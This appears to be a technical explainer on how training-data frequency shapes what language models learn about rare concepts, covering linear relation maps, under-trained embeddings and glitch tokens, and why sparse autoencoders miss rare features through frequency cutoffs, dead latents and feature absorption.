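$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{b} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \beta = 1.$$

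If Davis is $(3,1)$, the map gives $(3,2)$, which means "trumpet". If Stevens is $(2,2)$, it gives $(1,4)$, which means "guitar". Going from Davis's output to Stevens's is a change of $(-2,2)$. Applying $W^{-1}$ to that change gives an edit of $(-1,1)$, which moves Davis to $(2,2)$. With only two numbers, the edit makes Davis identical to Stevens. Representations in a real model have thousands of numbers, and Hernandez and colleagues use an approximate inverse based on the strongest directions in $W$. If the map gives the same answer as the model for 15 of 20 new musicians and the edit works for 18, faithfulness is 75% and causality is 90%.

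Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and found that faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of them. Causality was higher than faithfulness for nearly all 47, so a map can be good enough to edit an answer without reproducing the model's answers exactly.

### How many co-occurrences it takes

Merullo and colleagues applied this test to 25 of the factual relations, using GPT-J and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They dropped one relation, which matched landmarks with continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, and repeated the test at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, they had to count co-occurrences within whole documents instead. The 0.82 correlation is between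 co-occurrence and causality, and was calculated across relations using each relation's average count.

A relation counts as nearly linear here if its causality is above 0.9. On average, relations reached this threshold once they had more than roughly 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

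The stage of training made little difference. A relation that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens was very likely to be nearly linear already. A thousand co-occurrences is one per 41 million tokens at that stage but one per 2 billion after 2 trillion tokens, so the number of examples seems to matter more than their share of the text. Gu and colleagues found the opposite for synthetic biographies, but they measured whether a model stored arbitrary facts, not how it represented them. The evidence on timing is also mixed. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of entities more accurately than a search for their names, found that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns or forgets, and that when a fact first appears may also matter.

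The thresholds are averages across all the pairs in a relation, so a particular fact doesn't need 1,000 mentions. If ten of a relation's 100 pairs co-occur 10,000 times each and the other 90 co-occur ten times each, the average is 1,009 even though most of the pairs are rare. Some relations were nearly linear despite falling below the thresholds. The correlation between co-occurrence and linearity was also weaker, at 0.42, for eight relations that rely on common sense. Co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often texts express these relations, since a text can explain what historians do without using the phrase "researching history".

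Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because retraining the models with different counts was too expensive. Newer evidence suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and only 0.14 with subject frequency. These figures aren't directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, because they are based on faithfulness instead of causality and on counts of whole documents.

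A measure that ignored the relation predicted faithfulness better. Rohweder and colleagues put each subject into the neutral prompt "is known for" and estimated which words the model's activations made most available. Faithfulness was higher for relations where the model's own answers, right or wrong, ranked higher in this estimate (correlation 0.74). A country's activations may make its capital readily available whatever the question, while a company's may not do the same for its chief executive. Frequent co-occurrence of a subject and its answer could be one way a fact becomes this available.

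### Estimating frequency from form

If co-occurrence is correlated with linear form, the form should help predict how often terms appear in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model to estimate counts in OLMo's training text from faithfulness, causality, and the language model's accuracy and confidence. They tested the regression on each relation after fitting it on the others.

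For objects, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was equivalent to a factor of about 8, compared with a factor of 67 when the regression used only accuracy and confidence. The regression also worked on GPT-J without any counts from that model's training data, and 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten. This could help researchers study models whose makers publish the weights but not the training text.

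Estimates of co-occurrence were barely better than guessing the average, even though co-occurrence correlated more strongly with causality than object frequency did. That correlation compares whole relations, while the regression had to estimate individual pairs, most of which had counts close to the average. Individual estimates could also be very unstable. The regression estimated that Princess Diana's name appeared 5,826 times in GPT-J's training data when it used Prince William's link to her, and 131 times when it used Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094. The method can roughly separate common names from rare ones, but it can't reliably estimate how often a particular rare fact appeared in the training data.

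### Non-linear does not mean badly learned

A model can answer questions well about a relation that has no good linear map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers at most 6% of the time. They suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode the answer linearly at one layer. OLMo-7B placed stars in the right constellation 84% of the time with five examples in the prompt, although causality was only 44%. The stars had co-occurred with their constellations about 21 times on average, evidently enough for the model to learn most of them.

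The linear map only approximates the model, so its errors can be mistaken for a pull towards more common concepts in the model itself. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo 3 named every capital correctly, but the linear map reproduced only 12. It got seven of the nine countries in the original dataset right, but only five of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. Its wrong answers included famous cities, such as Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland.

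Non-linear knowledge may still be less useful. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built new relations by replacing the answers of old ones with arbitrary labels. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", Paris and Munich should both be "crab". They trained models on the labels of some places, without explaining the rule, and tested the models on other places. To measure how linear the original relation was, they trained a linear classifier to read its answers from the model's activations.

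Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy before the new training correlated with success on the held-out subjects in all 11 models, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlation was still 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, and 0.85 to 0.91 after controlling for how often the subjects appear in text. A model may therefore be able to state a fact but have trouble using it to learn something new. The experiment covers only relations in which several subjects share each answer, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of facts unique to one subject, such as the name of a company's chief executive.

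A linear map that works well is also weaker evidence of detailed knowledge than it seems. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the genders associated with occupations, university degrees and character traits worked about equally well on one another's subjects. They conclude that such maps mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country. For an obscure landmark, a successful map might show only that the model represents which country it is in, a property the landmark shares with many better-known places. The model could represent that property well while representing little else about the landmark.

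### Traces of a random start

Under-learning is easier to observe in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when the model begins processing it. Embeddings start out random, and in most models the training text changes a token's input embedding only when that token appears. The random values contain no information about language, so any trace of them left after training is a sign of under-learning. This evidence is unusually direct because researchers can detect the traces without deciding what the correct representation would be.

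Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, looked for these traces in 339 versions of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B saved during training. They divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency, measured the distances between the words in each group, and compared these with the distances at the end of training. More frequent words settled sooner. Only the 100 most common lost all correlation with their random initialization, and less frequent words generally kept more of it. Each appearance of a less frequent word changed its embedding more, but these words appeared far less often.

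All of these words are common by the standards of the long tail. Under Zipf's law, even the thousandth most common word would appear tens of thousands of times in a billion words. If each appearance removed 1% of what was left of the random start, 500 appearances would leave less than 1% of it, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain why these words keep a trace of it. Part of that trace may lie in directions that don't affect the model's predictions, so reducing prediction error wouldn't remove it. Grammar may also matter, because many of the most common words are function words like "the" and "of", and Papadimitriou and Prince could not separate the effect of frequency from that of function.

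They also found that after about the first 15% of training, the pairs of words whose embeddings moved closest together were mostly truly rare technical nouns and their plurals. A noun and its plural mean nearly the same thing, so the model was probably still learning what these words meant long after the general structure of its vocabulary had settled.

An older study, *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018), found that rare words often had poor embeddings at the end of training as well. It examined embeddings from a translation model and from word2vec, an earlier method that learns one list of numbers for each word. The study counted the least frequent 80% of the vocabulary as rare, and more than 90% of rare words' nearest neighbours were also rare, compared with about 80% expected by chance. The neighbours' meanings are better evidence, since those nearest to "Peking" included "quickest",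 "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" was far away. Common words usually had sensible neighbours, and their embeddings had moved about twice as far during training as those of rare words.

The extreme case is a token that almost never appears in a model's training text. This can happen because developers often choose the tokens using different text. The best-known example is the username "SolidGoldMagikarp". Such tokens can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

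Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, detected these tokens from the embeddings alone. An unseen token's input embedding stays at its small starting values or shrinks towards zero. Its output embedding, which the model uses to calculate the probability of producing that token, moves in much the same direction as those of other unseen tokens, because none of them is ever the right prediction. In an OLMo model, these signs also tracked how often tokens appeared in training, across ten orders of magnitude.

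Land and Bartolo then gave each model prompts that would normally make it repeat a token. Each model almost never repeated some tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary. GPT-NeoX and OLMo have essentially the same tokens, which GPT-NeoX's developers chose using its own training data. OLMo was trained on different data and failed on 178 of 993 suspect tokens, while GPT-NeoX failed on only 10. This suggests that the training data causes the problem, not the strings themselves.

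### Rare words made of common parts

Most rare concepts don't have this problem, because their names don't have their own tokens. A model reads the name of an obscure mineral as several pieces that are more common than the name itself, each with a well-trained embedding, and its layers combine these pieces with the context. Even among the whole words that Gong and colleagues studied, about 10% of the rare ones contained a hyphen and more than 30% were other grammatical forms of common words. A reader who has never seen such a word can often work out its meaning, and a model may be able to do the same.

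Hernandez and colleagues also fitted their linear maps to a subject's embedding instead of its activations in later layers, and these maps were much less faithful. This suggests that the early layers add much of the information about the subject, so a poor embedding doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the concept.

A rare name can also activate the associations of a more common one that shares some of its letters, even when the two have nothing else in common. When Rohweder and colleagues read out what OLMo 3 associated with the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", apparently because of the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the readout gave "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools.

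The model can sometimes still produce the right fact. Across 361 stars, the readout from the middle of the network placed the correct constellation among its top five words only 6% of the time. When the model wrote two short passages about each star, at least one mentioned the correct constellation 48% of the time.

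## Why sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts

Researchers need examples of what they are looking for before they can fit a linear map or train a classifier. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts, so in principle it could find a rare one that nobody thought to test. In practice, most of the latents it learns correspond to common concepts. Templeton and colleagues made the most direct measurements by looking up hundreds of concepts by name in Claude 3 Sonnet.

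### Looking up concepts by name

To check whether an SAE has a latent for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five latents that were most active on the last token and had Claude write an explanation of what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that said "especially Richard Feynman" just barely counted, while one about mid-20th-century physicists that mentioned Feynman only as an example did not.

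This test found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, even in the largest SAE. The two larger SAEs did cover more concepts than the smallest one. For example, both had a group of latents about earthquakes, while the smallest had nothing similar among its related latents.

Frequency largely determined which concepts had a latent. Chemical elements that appear often in text almost always had one, and those that appear rarely did not. Templeton and colleagues then measured this relationship for elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts whose names are single words with few other common meanings. The frequency a concept needed to have a latent was roughly the same in all four categories.

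In each SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents.

| Latents in the SAE | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | One mention in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | One mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | One mention in 12 million tokens |

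The largest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but it has latents for concepts only about 11 times rarer. The cutoff is also gradual, because a concept's chance of having a latent rises with its frequency along an S-shaped curve. Some concepts above the cutoff therefore have no latent, and some below it do.

A concept mentioned once in 12 million tokens is hardly rare for the model, since it would appear about 170,000 times in two trillion tokens of training text. A concept mentioned 2,000 times in that text appears once per billion tokens, and by the same rule an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to have one for that concept. If the model's activations had 4,096 dimensions, that SAE would have about 8 trillion parameters and would cover only one layer. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Claude's features,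 and that finding them all with current methods would take more computation than training Claude did.

The lookup test can be too strict or too generous. It misses a latent that is only the sixth most active, or one that responds before the last token. It can also pass a latent that usually responds to something else. For example, the name of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent describes only its strongest activations. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

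### What a latent is worth

The SAE's training loss explains why rare concepts lose out. Suppose a feature is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens. When it is present, a latent for it removes some reconstruction error, $e_i$, and adds a sparsity penalty, $c_i$. On all other tokens the latent is off and changes nothing. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p_i\,(e_i - c_i).$$

An SAE with $N$ latents minimizes its loss by using them for the $N$ features that lower it most. If the features are about equally strong, these are the $N$ most frequent ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work through the simplest case, where $e_i = 1$ and $c_i$ is the sparsity weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for a feature that is present on one token in a million lowers the average loss by $9\times10^{-7}$.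 For a feature present on one token in 100 million, the reduction is $9\times10^{-9}$, so it would take 100 such latents to lower the loss as much as the first one. The same argument applies to skills in the quantization model.

The formula may also explain why the cutoff is gradual. Features differ in strength, and a rare feature with ten times the net saving per appearance is worth as much as one that appears ten times as often. The derivation assumes that each latent responds to a single feature and that features never overlap, but Michaud, Gorton and McGrath acknowledge that neither assumption holds in practice.

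How fast the cutoff falls as $N$ grows depends on how feature frequencies are distributed. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the rarest feature to get a latent has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In Claude the cutoff fell roughly as $1/N$, which implies $\alpha$ is close to zero, as in Zipf's law. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the cutoff would have fallen nearly 40-fold between the smallest and largest SAEs instead of about 11-fold. The argument doesn't explain why the cutoff is so close to $1/N$ itself rather than five or ten times higher.

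A shortage of latents can't be the whole explanation either, because the largest SAE had about 22 million dead latents and still missed many boroughs. It may have had too few training examples of them. Templeton and colleagues note that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. A training run of limited length would then produce a cutoff by itself, and that cutoff would partly determine the number of alive latents.

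An SAE usually sees much less text than the model it is trained on. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. A concept that appears once in 15 million tokens would appear only about 2,700 times in that text. They also found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew in proportion to the number of latents raised to the power 0.65. At that rate, an SAE with a thousand times as many latents would train on only about 90 times as much text, leaving each latent with about an eleventh as many examples. Gao and colleagues note that this trend has to break at some point.

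### Latents spent on common curves

So far, we have treated each feature as either present or absent, so one latent is enough to represent it. Some features may have more structure. For instance, a model could represent the months of the year as points around a circle, with December next to January. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath call this kind of feature a manifold, and were concerned that an SAE might use a great many latents to represent a single manifold.

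When small sparse autoencoders were trained on points from a circle, each latent in a four-latent model responded to a wide arc. With 24 latents, each responded to a narrow arc, and the loss was slightly lower. The loss kept falling as dozens of latents were added, a pattern called tiling. Each extra latent helps only a little, but if the circle is present on a large share of tokens, it can reduce the total loss more than a latent for a rare concept would.

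Suppose the circle is the most common feature and its loss with $n$ latents is $n^{-\beta}$, while every other feature needs only one latent. The loss is lowest when one more latent would save as much on the circle as on the next undiscovered feature. If $D$ is the number of features found, this happens at about

$$\beta\, n^{-(1+\beta)} = D^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad n + D = N .$$

With 100 million latents, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the circle takes about 97 million latents and the SAE finds about 3 million features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath simulated the same situation, with $\beta$ much smaller than $\alpha$, and also found 3 million. Making the SAE ten times larger would then yield only about five times as many features. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, however, extra latents on the circle soon stop reducing the loss much, and the number of features found grows in proportion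 to the number of latents.

It is unclear whether this happens in real models. The team measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. But real features also vary in strength, so the points fill a thick shell instead of a thin surface. When the team added this variation, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, which would be four for a circle. The team considers this probably the strongest argument against tiling being a serious problem.

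Existing SAEs show little sign of latents tiling a curve. Such latents should have neighbours that point in almost the same direction. Among Google's SAEs for a small Gemma 2 model, some had between 10 and 100 latents like this, but in the one SAE that researchers examined, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead. For an image model, a larger share of SAE latents were nearly parallel, but these could be duplicates.

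The paper's appendix estimates $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly the latents' firing rates fall in two of the Gemma SAEs, which would make tiling possible. But the measured slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, and the paper's formula for the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative, well outside the range where tiling crowds out other features. Firing rates may not match the frequencies of the underlying features, so this is weak evidence either way.

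*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a milder form of tiling in real language models. In the middle layers of ten models, a few extremely large values caused between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the activations to lie along a single direction. A single latent could represent this direction, but SAEs typically used between 38 and 106 latents that each pointed partly along it. That is about 1% of the alive latents, too few to explain many missing concepts. However, the SAEs were small, with only four latents per dimension, and SAEs may use fewer latents to tile a straight line than a curve.

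Their results also show that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that an SAE has captured rare concepts. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of the variance lay along the one dominant direction, and the SAEs missed a third of the small remainder, which contains most of what distinguishes one text from another. The information an SAE misses can strongly affect the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4's predictions became only about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation.

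### Dead latents

The three SAEs for Claude had about 21,000, 1.5 million and 22 million dead latents. Some of these may be working latents for concepts too rare to appear in the ten-million-token sample. But a truly dead latent never fires on anything, so it is unused capacity and doesn't represent any concept.

Most dead latents probably belong to this second group, because better training can prevent them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions. With two changes to the training method, only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE, which had 16 million, were dead on the same ten-million-token test. If most dead latents detected very rare things, an SAE that large should have had many more of them.

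A dead latent stays dead because it gets no gradient during training. Its strength is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i)$. If the value inside the brackets is well below zero on every token, the strength is zero, and a small change to $\mathbf{w}_i$ or $b_i$ leaves it at zero, so the gradient for both is zero. The latent's decoder direction has no gradient either, because the decoder multiplies it by a strength of zero.

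Many latents are already dead when training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost none of the latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. They traced the difference to dimensions of the activations whose average is large compared with how much they vary. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average of the activations, a latent's input at the start of training is

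$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent that starts with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension gets −10 from it on every token. The other dimensions usually add or subtract only about 1, so the latent never fires. With a weight of +0.01, it fires on every token.

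Simon and colleagues measure the severity of these outliers by $\gamma = \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert/\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. For a sample of 100,000 tokens, they predict that the share of latents stuck below zero at the start is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. This share is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$, and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. It can't exceed half, because about half of the latents start out pointing towards the average instead of away from it. More latents die in SAEs that keep only the strongest few on each token, since the same ones can win every time. Across 454 layers from language, image, protein and genetic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation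 of 0.82 with the share stuck below zero and 0.89 with the share that never made it into the strongest few.

Subtracting the average from the activations before they reach the latents fixes this. For AlphaFold3, it lowered the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. An SAE can also learn to subtract the average during training, but slowly. With artificial data and $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

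Gao and colleagues' two changes address other causes. They initialize each latent to detect the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction, and they use an auxiliary loss to train dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss helps little when outliers are severe, because latents stuck below zero get no gradient from it either.

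Outliers probably don't explain the pattern in Claude. All three SAEs were trained on the same layer, so $\gamma$ was the same, yet the larger SAEs had far higher shares of dead latents. Simon and colleagues also trained SAEs without dead latents for every language model they tried. More likely causes are the sparsity penalty, which can switch latents off during training, and too little training text for so many latents.

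Dead latents can cause an SAE to miss concepts. In ESM3, a protein model, Simon and colleagues looked for latents matching 187 known biological concepts. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents had matches for 73. Subtracting the average activation raised this to 127, and even an SAE with only 2,048 latents then matched 100. The protein model was the same each time, so at least 54 of the concepts that the ordinary SAE missed were in the activations. In Claude, however, reviving every dead latent in the largest SAE would lower the cutoff only from about one mention in 12 million tokens to one in 34 million.

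### Training on text where the concept is common

Researchers can train an SAE on text in which the rare concepts appear more often, instead of adding latents. If physics makes up a thousandth of a text collection, a concept that appears only in physics is a thousand times more frequent in the physics text alone. By the cutoff rule, an SAE with a thousandth as many latents could then find it.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) built what they call a specialised SAE for physics. They started with an existing SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the model Gemma-2B. They used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed to search a large web collection for similar text, then continued training the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they retrieved. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the SAE on a different kind of physics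 text.

To measure coverage of rare tokens, the researchers calculated which tokens each latent makes the model more likely to produce. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent promoted most. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE with the same extra training on general text, and many of these tokens were physics terms. This is indirect evidence about concepts, because a latent that promotes a rare word doesn't necessarily respond to the concept behind it.

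Rare concepts can still lose out to common ones within physics, so Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average of the losses $L_j$ on the $n$ examples in a batch. The tilted version minimises

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,tL_j}\right),$$

which gives more weight to the worst examples as $t$ grows. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, their average is 2. The tilted loss is 3.7 with $t = 1$ and 4.9 with $t = 10$, so almost the only way to lower it is to improve the worst example. In the physics tests, a larger $t$ shifted coverage further towards rare tokens. The latents also responded to a broader range of text, which made them better for detecting rare concepts but less precise for controlling them.

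Muhamed and colleagues got mixed results from a practical test. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. The table gives its accuracy on the combination where it did worst.

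| SAE | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of its size | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Without any changes, the classifier scored 24.4%. The specialised SAE did much better at first, but retraining nearly eliminated its advantage. It kept a large advantage only when the team removed most of the general SAE's latents before specialising it. Gender and profession are also common concepts, so the test shows that specialised SAEs are useful when latents are missing, but not that they help with rare concepts. The method also depends on suitable seed text. Researchers can use it to study a chosen field more closely, but they are less likely to find a rare abstraction that no one has thought of.

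SAEs for specialised models have the same advantage, since all of their training text comes from one field. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They had GPT-4o describe what each latent responds to, then predict from the description whether the latent would be active on new examples. They scored these predictions from 0 to 1, where random guessing would score about 0.5.

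Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between how often a latent is active and how well its description predicts its activity. One latent responded to a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high). It was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, or 0.03%, but its description scored 0.97, among the highest. The most frequently active latent, which was active on 99.3% of samples, scored 0.40. Good descriptions were unusual at any frequency, with only 1.8% of latents scoring above 0.75.

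So a rarely active latent can be clear and specific. But 0.03% is about one sample in 3,100, and the cutoff rule would predict that an SAE of this size has latents for concepts as rare as one in 16,000. A raised hemidiaphragm is rare in ordinary text but fairly common in chest X-ray reports, and this SAE was trained only on those reports.

### Did the model or the SAE fail to learn the concept?

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Claude's training text, so a concept that was rare for the SAE had usually been rare for Claude too. If the SAE missed such a concept, Claude may have represented it only weakly, which would make $e_i$ small. Or Claude may have represented it well, and the SAE missed it because $p_i$ was small. They acknowledge that their study can't separate these explanations.

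Comparing the three SAEs settles some cases. They were trained on the same layer of the same model, so if a concept has a latent in the largest SAE but not in the smallest, it was present in Claude's activations and the smallest SAE missed it. Concepts near the largest SAE's cutoff had also probably appeared in Claude's training data far more often than the roughly 1,000 co-occurrences at which relations in OLMo-7B became nearly linear on average. For concepts with a few hundred mentions, both explanations remain plausible.

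The radiology study has the same problem. Bouzid and colleagues added a latent's direction to MAIRA-2's activations to see whether the report changed in the way the latent's description implied. Among 50 accurately described latents, more frequently active ones tended to have more of the intended effect (rank correlation 0.40). The researchers suggest that the model learned the more frequent concepts better. But they trained the SAE on part of the model's own training data, so the SAE may have estimated the rarer directions less accurately.

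Researchers could separate the two explanations with an SAE whose training text has different concept frequencies from the model's. Two recent sets of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models nearly allow this test. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an open collection of educational web pages, while Qwen-Scope used Qwen's own training data. However, the first set is for chat models and the second for models without chat training, and outsiders can't count concepts in Qwen's private data. The SAEs that He, Wang and colleagues tested on the smallest model also had only about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, so the cutoff rule would limit them to concepts that appear at least once in every 16,000 or 65,000 tokens.

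An OLMo model would be a better choice because its training text is public. Researchers could pick concepts that differ in frequency in that text, then train the SAE on a dataset in which they are all equally common. If the concepts that were rare for OLMo still lacked latents, the probable cause would be weak features in the model itself. If they had latents as often as the other concepts did, the SAE's training data would be the more likely cause of the missing latents.

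Even then, a missing latent wouldn't show that the model lacks the information. Several latents can identify a concept together, as in the New York City example, and a thousand latents can form almost 500,000 pairs. The information could also be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance in Claude. Or it could be in a layer other than the middle one, which was the only layer Templeton and colleagues studied.

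When a borough has no latent, researchers could look for the information by training a linear classifier to recognise the borough from Claude's activations, then from the SAE's reconstruction, and then from the difference between the two. If the classifier works on the reconstruction, several latents probably represent the borough together. If it works only on the activations and the difference, the SAE has lost the information. If it fails on all three, Claude may represent the borough in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

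## Splitting, absorption and instability: are rarely active latents noise?

An SAE can mislead researchers even about the concepts it represents. A latent may cover only part of a concept, fail to activate on clear examples of it, or have no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same activations. Rarely active latents seem the most likely to be noise. But a latent that activates on few tokens doesn't necessarily represent a rare concept, because how often it activates also depends on how the SAE divides concepts among its latents.

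### Splitting and absorption

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Each latent in the larger SAEs had a narrower meaning and a direction close to that of the original latent, a pattern called feature splitting.

Suppose San Francisco is mentioned once in every 100,000 tokens. A single latent for it would fire at that rate, but if eleven latents split the mentions evenly, each would fire once in 1.1 million tokens. A latent for a small town mentioned once in 1.1 million tokens would fire just as rarely. Selecting rarely active latents to find rare concepts will therefore also turn up latents that each cover only some of the mentions of a famous city.

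Splitting does little harm when the pieces are easy to find. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe an SAE for Gemma 2 with one latent for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Together they detect the letter well. The team also found a more troublesome pattern, which they named absorption. In another SAE for the same model, a latent that detects tokens starting with "s" stays off for "short", and a latent for "short" is active instead. The direction of the "short" latent overlaps only slightly with the first-letter direction, but the latent activates strongly enough to compensate. Switching off the "short" latent made Gemma much less likely to name the right letter, but this had little effect once the team had removed the first-letter component from the latent's direction.

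The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ of length one. The activations for "short" are then $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$. Two separate latents reconstruct them perfectly at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent with the direction $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$ also does, at a penalty of only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$.

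Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which a general feature was present in 25% of examples and a specific one in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned a clean latent for each. When the specific feature appeared only alongside the general one, the SAE learned to leave the general latent off in those cases. The average penalties show why:

$$\text{separate latents: } 0.25\lambda + 0.05\lambda = 0.30\lambda, \qquad \text{absorption: } 0.20\lambda + 0.05\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 0.27\lambda .$$

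Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active latents. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), gives average rates of up to about 35%. These rates are for first letters, and rates for other kinds of concept may differ. Chanin and colleagues also think their measure misses some cases, because it counts only those in which a single latent clearly takes over.

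Absorption can mislead someone studying rare concepts in two ways. An SAE might have a latent for noble gases and separate latents for helium, neon and argon, but none for krypton or xenon, which fall below its frequency cutoff. If the three specific latents absorb the general one, the noble-gas latent is active only on krypton and xenon. Even if the model represents all five as noble gases, a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't treat helium as one, or that it has a strange category containing only the obscure gases.

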